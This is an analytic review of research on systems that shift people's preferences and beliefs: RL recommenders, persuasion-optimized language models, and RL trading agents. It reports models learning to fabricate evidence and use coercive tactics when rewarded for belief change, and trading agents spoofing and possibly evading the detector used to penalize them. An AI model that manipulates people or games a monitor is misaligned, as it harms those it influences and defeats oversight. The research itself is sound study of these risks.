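Many feeds rank posts by predicting what a user will do with each one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it. Engineers train these predictors on records of past behavior. The system combines the predictions for each post into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

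Reinforcement learning instead trains the system on the total engagement from a long series of recommendations. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of cooking videos but only 30% of the first ten political arguments they see, then comes to like the arguments and clicks on 50% of the rest. Over 50 recommendations, cooking gets 20 clicks and politics gets 3 + 20 = 23. A click predictor starts with cooking because 40% is more than 30%, while a system trained on the total can learn to start with politics.

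The click predictor may also change the user. If it happens to show some political clips and the user develops a taste for them, it will then show more of them. But its training doesn't credit the early clips for the later clicks, so it isn't directly rewarded for creating the taste.

Company testing can favor recommenders that change what users want, even if each one learned only from single clicks. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run experiments to find the algorithms that keep users coming back. If a company keeps whichever version does best over several weeks, it may select one that changes its users.

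### Simulated users who become more predictable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a company could predict preference shifts before deploying a recommender, and train the recommender to avoid them. It tests the idea on simulated users because nobody can observe people's true preferences directly.

Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is the content of each item. The user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one, with a probability proportional to

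share of the item in the mix × exp(β × engagement)

A higher β makes the user more predictable. Suppose half the items match the user's preference perfectly and the other half are at a right angle to it. At β = 1, the user picks a matching item 73% of the time, so average engagement is 0.73. At β = 4, the user picks one 98% of the time, and average engagement is 0.98.

Carroll and colleagues started the users at around 130 degrees and created two places on the circle where users are more predictable than those nearby. Predictability, β, reaches 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so a recommender can earn much more from users it has moved to the second place. The users' preferences do move, because users expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one and drift towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy.

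The table shows total scores over ten steps. The second column shows engagement as the recommender would measure it. The other columns show scores for the same chosen items based on the preferences users started with, and on those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
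| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by gathering users in one region of the circle. Given their starting preferences, the users would have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

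### Predicting a shift and penalizing it

A real company would not know the rules by which its users change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a human model on 7,500 simulated histories that contained only what a platform can record, namely the items offered and the items chosen. The method has four steps:

1. A network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. An assumed rule of choice turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
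2. The new recommender proposes a mix of items, and the model simulates the user's choice.
3. The program adds both to the history and repeats the process.
4. It averages many simulated futures to estimate where users' preferences would go.

Another model uses someone's later choices to infer what they probably liked at the start, then simulates how their preferences would have changed under a different recommender. It starts from those initial preferences because an old recommender may already have pushed people to an extreme, and a forecast based on their present preferences would miss that shift.

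Carroll and colleagues treat large departures from two "safe" reference points as suspect, without trying to define a bad shift. The reference points are the user's starting preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. In penalized training, the recommender's reward for an item is the sum of its values under the user's current preferences and both reference points. An item worth 0.9 under current preferences, 0.2 under starting preferences and 0.4 under random-feed preferences gets a reward of 1.5. An item with values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gets 1.9, so the recommender favors it despite the lower engagement.

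The penalty worked in the simulation, but it cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below that of the unpenalized short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. With the penalty in place, the long-horizon system did better than the short-sighted one on the three measures combined. Planning ahead can help a system avoid shifting users' preferences as well as shift them, so its effect depends on what the reward includes.

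The penalty also worked when the recommender trained entirely against the learned human model. On the original simulated users, the penalized recommender scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The human model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and badly underestimated how far that system had departed from the reference points. A company could use such a model to compare recommenders, but it would be risky to approve a recommender because its estimated shift fell below some limit.

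### How much depends on the assumed psychology

Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed a simulation in which manipulation is rewarded, and they say this will not be true of all real settings. Other simulations make different assumptions about how preferences change and produce different strategies.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a system that recommends 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Every post from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

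The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. If the user was left-wing, it next showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them, and then switched to left-wing posts for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom its choices could not polarize, it recommended centrist posts.

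This strategy can get more clicks than showing only left-wing posts, which would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the expected total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. But a much simpler program, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stayed with the most successful source, got about as many clicks as the learned strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can settle on polarizing users even when a harmless policy would get a similar number of clicks. The simple program wasn't a completely harmless comparison, though, because about a third of its random posts came from the opposing side and so also polarized users a little.

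*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If a user's liking for an item starts at 0.5 out of 1, and each showing moves them with a step size of 0.1, their liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender can therefore get a user to strongly like almost any item they mildly like, just by showing it repeatedly. People who began with different tastes end up clustered around the items the platform has.

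Even a short-sighted recommender will cause large shifts in this world. Dean and Morgenstern show that it could instead hold preferences roughly steady by choosing at random from a mix of items whose effects on preferences balance out. Their proof requires a sufficiently varied catalog and users who become less impressionable over time. They also mention evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which would make narrowing someone's taste less profitable.

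A recommender might do best by showing people what they hate, repeating what they like, or offering variety, depending on how they react. Kasirzadeh and Evans relied on an earlier study to assume that exposure to opposing views increases polarization, but field evidence gives this assumption little support. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 American Facebook users in which showing people more from sources outside their own political camp had no measurable effect on polarization.

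### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

That experiment was one of several that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports another, with more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not change significantly.

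A third experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. People saw far less political news, again with no substantive effect on their attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* studied advertising rather than ranking. It found that removing political ads for six weeks made no detectable difference either, based on 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users.

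These samples are large enough to rule out big effects within a few months, but not effects that build up slowly. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while polarization in the country has grown by 1.1. An effect of 0.03 added every six weeks would reach 1.1 in under five years. Nobody has shown that the effect builds up this way, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media is a major cause of polarization.

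### X's feed and lasting effects

Most people in the Meta experiments had already used a ranked feed for years, so an experiment that only switches ranking off can miss effects the ranking has already had on them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the study could test switching ranking on as well as off.

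| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and they were small but not trivial. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

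The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more political activists and far fewer news organizations. People then began to follow some of the accounts it had shown them. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological one. Posts from such accounts would appear in a chronological feed too, which helps explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could also explain Meta's null results, but they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from other users for reasons the study did not measure.

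Ranking that targets people's feelings about the opposing party can also change those feelings quickly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, moving hostile political posts up for some and down for others. Northeastern University reports that feelings towards the opposing party cooled by about two points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved up, and warmed by about two points when they were moved down. One of the researchers said that participants basically couldn't notice the reordering.

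### What people say they want

What people engage with also differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The users rated every post without knowing which list it came from. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's posts very slightly more than the latest ones, but they wanted its political posts less.

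Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts by the users' own ratings. The resulting feed was happier and less hostile, mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by what people say they want would thus remove some of the hostility that engagement ranking adds, but it might also make their feeds more one-sided. The ratings measured immediate reactions, so they don't show whether either ranking changes people permanently.

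### Did any platform learn to shift preferences?

The X experiments show that ranking can change people, but they don't show that a system learned to change them. Kasirzadeh and Evans derive a useful test for this from causal diagrams. By their test, a recommender exploits preference shifts if it learned a different policy from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

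A platform could approximate this test by training two recommenders on the same content, one for single clicks and one for long-run engagement. It would then check whether the second recommender changed its users more, and whether those users engaged more after everyone returned to an identical feed. None of the experiments above did this. On X, engagement and conservative opinions rose together, but posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because the posts were more engaging from the start, rather than because their views had changed.

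It is also unclear how many platforms train their recommenders to optimize long-term outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendation, but neither of the two company papers they cite is mainly about ranking a feed. One, from 2018, describes a general toolkit, and the other, from 2020, describes a way to decide how often to send things such as notifications. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning work led by YouTube, Meta and others had brought significant gains in real use.

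Company papers describe recommender systems that count rewards over widely varying periods. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), a YouTube team added up rewards over four to ten hours in its live tests. The Chinese video app Kuaishou reported in 2023 that it had fully launched a system trained to shorten the time before users returned, counted over several sessions. Rewards counted over a few hours give a system little credit for slowly changing someone's taste, while rewards for repeated visits could give it more. Companies can change their algorithms without telling researchers, so these papers don't establish what the platforms use in 2026.

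A company could also shift opinions on purpose. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to change users' political views. Because the study rewarded influence directly, it provides little evidence about whether an ordinary engagement objective would also lead recommenders to change users' views.

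### Changed compared with what?

Defenders of recommender systems can reply that every recommendation changes people a little, as do newspapers, teachers and friends. A platform has to show something, and no choice is neutral, which is a serious problem for measuring harmful shifts in what users want.

People's preferences change even without a recommender, so their starting preferences are a poor baseline. The alternatives also have flaws. A random feed can itself change preferences, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation it moved users towards 80 degrees. A chronological feed depends on whom people follow, and Milli and colleagues point out that ranking influences both that choice and what others post. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that a chronological feed of friends' original posts would probably perform very differently from one that draws on everything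 available. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a person who could see and absorb all available content, but no such person exists.

The reply shows that a platform couldn't leave people exactly as they would otherwise have been. But we can still compare two feeds. The X study found that one feed led to more conservative views than another, although neither was neutral. The point about incentives also still holds. Two recommenders might change people equally, but if only one earns more reward as a result, only that one's training will strengthen whatever produces the change, whether or not users would welcome the change.

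Deciding who should judge the change is harder. Someone whose taste a feed has altered may sincerely prefer the new feed, so asking them afterwards partly measures how well the feed changed their taste. Asking them beforehand would penalize changes they might come to welcome, such as an unexpected love of opera. Carroll and colleagues' penalty gives equal weight to current preferences and both reference points, which is reasonable for an experiment, but a platform would still have to decide which of them should prevail when they conflict.

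## Language models trained to persuade

A language model trained to persuade has one task, changing a person's opinion, and is scored on how far that opinion moves in one conversation. A feed that ranks posts by engagement may also change opinions, but as a side effect.

The largest study of such models, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Its headline figure of 76,977 participants is the number of responses. According to the methods section of the version published in *Science*, these came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

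Each participant answered three questions about how much they agreed with a political statement, and their rating was the average, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for the statement, and answered the same questions again. The effect is the average final rating in this group minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points, which could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

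### Two ways to train a persuader

The team first fine-tuned two open Llama models, one small and one large, to imitate the persuader in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from its first experiment.

The second method used a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict the person's final attitude from the conversation so far. It then worked like this:

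1. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies.
2. The reward model predicts the person's attitude after each one.
3. The system sends the reply with the highest prediction.
4. The person answers, and the process starts again.

If three replies have predicted attitudes of 54, 57 and 61, the person sees the third reply, whether or not it is true. Cicero's message filter removed only a few of the worst candidates, so it selected much less strongly for influence.

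Imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. The small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This gain is probably the source of the study's claim that post-training (any training after a model has learned to predict text) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write very similar candidates, which leaves the reward model little to choose between.

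### Prompts, size and personal data

Instructions alone made a large difference. A model told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views before arguing, were both less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

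A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, so the developer's later training mattered more than even a hundredfold increase in scale.

Personal data helped least. Giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as their age and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring about targeted propaganda, but it also means a persuader can do well without knowing anything about its audience.

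### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

The team used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate their accuracy. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

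| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama) | +0.26 | +4.89 |

The instruction to use facts also made claims less accurate, although the team never rewarded falsehood. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% with others. In the combinations the team expected to be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

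False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. Telling the large Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

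Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pressed for more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. This fits the results for the instruction to use facts, which took the newer GPT-4o from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. It fits the results for the reward model less well, because the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points, so the reward model must have been selecting for something besides the number of claims.

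*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. A reward based on the listener's opinion therefore doesn't penalize false claims.

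False claims seem to help a persuader more when the position it argues for is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at about 11. Few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, whereas most policy questions offer some to both sides, so a persuader on policy probably loses little by sticking to them.

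These false beliefs were also easy to reverse. When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief fell below where it had started.

### Reinforcement learning for belief change

The reward model in the 2025 study chose among replies but didn't retrain the model that wrote them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to persuade another AI model. The trained model plays the prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and the other model plays a juror. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can count any evidence that isn't on the list as fabricated.

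The reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average shift produced by the smaller of the two main models from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. Fabricating also carried over to conversations about selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

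Some of the false claims were deception in the sense that the model could recognize them as false when asked, while others looked more like hallucination. As training went on, the models' fabrications became more obvious, yet the models became worse at spotting them. Wei and colleagues then trained the models to detect fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before, so a failure to recognize fabrications can't be the whole explanation for their behavior.

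Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each of 11 forbidden tactics that appeared in a conversation. A prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 from this juror, so three tactics were enough to cancel a perfect result. Use of the tactics fell by more than half, but the belief shift grew by only about a quarter, and false or distorted claims were harder to remove than coercion. Starting from examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model gave a better compromise.

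The same AI model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used, so the results may partly reflect that model's quirks. People might reward fabrication less than the model did, although the evidence on their ability to notice it isn't encouraging.

### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, conversations in favor of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 and 5.9 points. This second comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to display, so the researchers had to use an adjusted result from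 an earlier experiment.

These figures count people who end up on one side, so they can't be compared with points on a 0–100 scale. The comparison was also uneven, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words in seven turns.

The second experiment tested newer models without a new advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. The instruction to use facts, copied from the 2025 study, gave no overall advantage. It increased Claude's effect but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with more sources and numbers weren't noticeably more persuasive. They rated the use of sources and numbers on a five-point scale instead of counting claims, so their results don't contradict the 2025 study outright. But the link between facts and persuasion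 evidently depends on the model.

The 2026 study of expert humans tested AI against stronger opponents. Its 56 elite debaters chose the issues, were paid for time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

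Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write about 55 words per message instead of 294 and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Much of its apparently superhuman skill seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of expert humans, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single conversation can therefore have a small effect that lasts most of a year. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase this effect.

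A model that is good at changing people's opinions may not be the best at changing their actions. In the second of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points on average, and by 23.7 when the model could combine several persuasion strategies. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

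AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either conversation.

### Would anyone listen outside a survey?

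All of these participants had agreed to take part in paid research. In the 2025 study, they could leave after two rounds and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they weren't staying only because they had to. Still, they had set aside time for the study, unlike a voter with other things to look at on their phone. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the petition study that this kind of attention may be hard to get elsewhere.

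The total effect depends heavily on how many people are reached. If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average across all voters moves by 0.2 points, or by 0.03 if only 15% of the effect lasts until polling day. A small shift could still decide a close election, particularly if one side reached many more people, but survey figures can't be read as forecasts.

The people in these experiments also had little reason to resist persuasion. By contrast, Cicero's human opponents knew they were playing against a machine competing for their territory, and they followed its suggestions about half as often as each other's. A voter who knows that a campaign runs the chatbot may be more guarded too, although the study of expert humans cites evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

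There is little evidence from real elections. Experiments published in 2025 tested chatbots on voters in three elections. Chen and colleagues point out that these experiments compared the chatbots' effects with those of advertisements only by using figures from older studies of different people. Campaigns reportedly now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. None of the studies described above measured how anyone voted.

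### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of AI persuasion since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

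The techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative, but the ban covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect, and under the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, published in the same month, a system may also learn manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it. A company whose reward model had learned such a technique could not defend itself by saying that it had asked only for persuasion.

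The distortion requirement excludes ordinary persuasion. Under the guidelines, an appeal is lawful if it is transparent and leaves people able to decide for themselves. A chatbot is allowed to give sound arguments for a pension plan, however effective they are, but probably not to invent returns to get someone to hand over their savings.

Harm is the hardest condition to apply to political persuasion. The Act and the guidelines mainly address damage to people's health or finances, judged by factors such as its severity, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Someone who moves ten points towards supporting a higher minimum wage after hearing 25 claims, a third of them false, has been misled, but it is hard to say what significant harm they have suffered. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, subject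 to the same harm requirement.

The EU AI Act deals with elections mainly by classing systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. This will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight instead of a ban. Tools that only help a campaign organize its work, and whose output voters never see directly, are exempt.

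## Trading agents that learn to spoof

A trading agent can mislead people without words by *spoofing*, which means placing orders it intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In simulated markets, agents rewarded only for profit have learned to spoof without anyone instructing them to. These experiments don't measure how often agents in real markets do it.

### What traders read in an order book

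Most exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A *limit order* is an offer at a stated price, and it stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A *market order* immediately accepts the best price available. The best bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will take.

Many traders compare the number of shares waiting on each side. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the imbalance as

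(shares at best bid − shares at best ask) / (shares at best bid + shares at best ask)

With 500 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. If someone adds a bid for 1,500 shares, the imbalance rises to 1,500/2,500, or 0.6. Cartea and colleagues call a book "buy-heavy" when the imbalance is above one third. Other traders tend to treat a surplus of buyers as good news about the shares, so they raise their estimate of the price and buy before it goes up. They can't distinguish a bid that its owner plans to cancel from a real one.

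In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders bought about 33 Apple shares a second when the book was buy-heavy and about 20 when it was balanced. An offer to sell at the best ask had a 19% chance of finding a buyer within a second in a buy-heavy book, compared with 13% in a balanced one. A seller who could make the book look buy-heavy might therefore sell sooner. But these figures come from ordinary trading, where a buy-heavy book often reflects real demand, so a fake order could have a weaker effect.

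Human traders make money by spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange and a record American settlement of $920 million in 2020.

### An agent rewarded only for profit

Byrd wanted to know whether a well-meaning developer could build a spoofing agent by accident. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast programs that used it to predict short-term price movements. Byrd added one learning agent, which described its situation with seven yes-or-no features:

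- whether it owns shares
- whether it bought them on good terms
- whether buying now looks cheap
- whether selling now would reach its profit target
- whether selling now would exceed its maximum loss
- whether it has unfilled orders
- whether the price has moved since it placed them

The agent could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel its open orders, replace an old bid with a new one, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. It kept a table of ratings much like the one for noughts and crosses, except that each rating was an estimate of the long-run reward for one action in one state.

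An agent can spoof by combining these actions, none of which is spoofing by itself. It buys shares, places bids, waits for the order-book readers to push the price up, sells, and then cancels the bids before they are filled. The agent has no model of the readers and only needs to find that this sequence tends to end in a profit.

To measure spoofing, Byrd wrote a program designed to spoof, then trained a neural network to distinguish its behavior from that of the other traders. This detector takes 20 consecutive orders and cancellations and outputs a score from 0 to 1. Byrd found that it needed only the type of each item (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell). In a test on data from the same simulation, the detector missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

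Byrd then used the detector to guide two further versions of the agent. One version's reward for a profitable sale was

profit × (1 − detector reading)

so a profit of $1,000 with a reading of 0.8 counted as only $200. The other version applied the same discount to its ratings when choosing an action. Its probability of choosing action a was proportional to

exp(rating of a × (1 − detector reading if it takes a))

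Suppose a suspicious action has a rating of 4 and an innocent one has a rating of 1. Without guidance, the agent chooses the suspicious action 95% of the time. If that action would produce a reading of 0.9, guidance discounts its rating to 0.4, and the agent chooses it 35% of the time. The formula is flawed because discounting a negative rating raises it toward zero, which makes a suspicious action more likely.

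Each version trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times. The table gives daily averages in simulated dollars. The last column leaves out the order-book reader with the fastest connection to the exchange, which did somewhat better than the other nine.

| Agent | Profit | Detector reading | Result for each order-book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted (can only buy at once, sell or wait) | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
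| Unconstrained | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Guided through its choice of action | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

The unconstrained agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and its detector reading was close to 0.842, the reading for a spoofing strategy that Byrd wrote by hand. The unconstrained agent's profit depended heavily on bid size. The table shows the result for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, the agent earned almost $121,000, and with bids of 750 shares, it earned less than $24,000.

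Byrd's averages imply that the ten traders who read the order book lost a total of about $7 million a day to other traders, and the spoofing agent got less than 1% of that. The rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. The agent's reward counted only its own profit, so it was not penalized for causing these losses.

### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector reading. The agents were trained to avoid high readings, so low readings alone don't show that they stopped manipulating the market.

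The other results are mixed. Guidance cut the readers' losses by almost 90% and eliminated the rare but catastrophic losses that the unconstrained agent suffered, which Byrd thinks occurred when another trader accepted a bid that the agent didn't want filled. The guided agents were therefore behaving differently from the unconstrained one. But they still earned about 40 times as much as an honest strategy that Byrd had written by hand, and each reader lost nearly 50 times as much as with the restricted agent.

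Some of the remaining profit may have been earned honestly. Neither the restricted agent nor the honest strategy placed a bid and waited, so Byrd had no measure of how much a trader could earn by doing so in good faith. The readers would also react to a large genuine bid, and might lose money as a result.

The guided agents may instead have found sequences of orders that fooled the readers without triggering the detector. The detector ignores size and price, so it can't distinguish a bid for 2,500 shares from a bid for one. An agent might also evade it by leaving a large bid in place for longer or mixing other orders into the sequence. The average reading of 0.043 could mean that every sequence looked slightly suspicious, or that about one in 23 looked almost certainly like spoofing.

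Byrd doesn't report how many of the agents' large bids were cancelled, or results from a second detector that wasn't used in training. Either would help to settle this. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as market making, the ordinary business of offering both to buy and to sell. That model was trained against a detector specifically to escape it. Byrd's guided agents had a similar incentive, since they could keep more of their reward by lowering the detector's reading in any way that preserved the profit.

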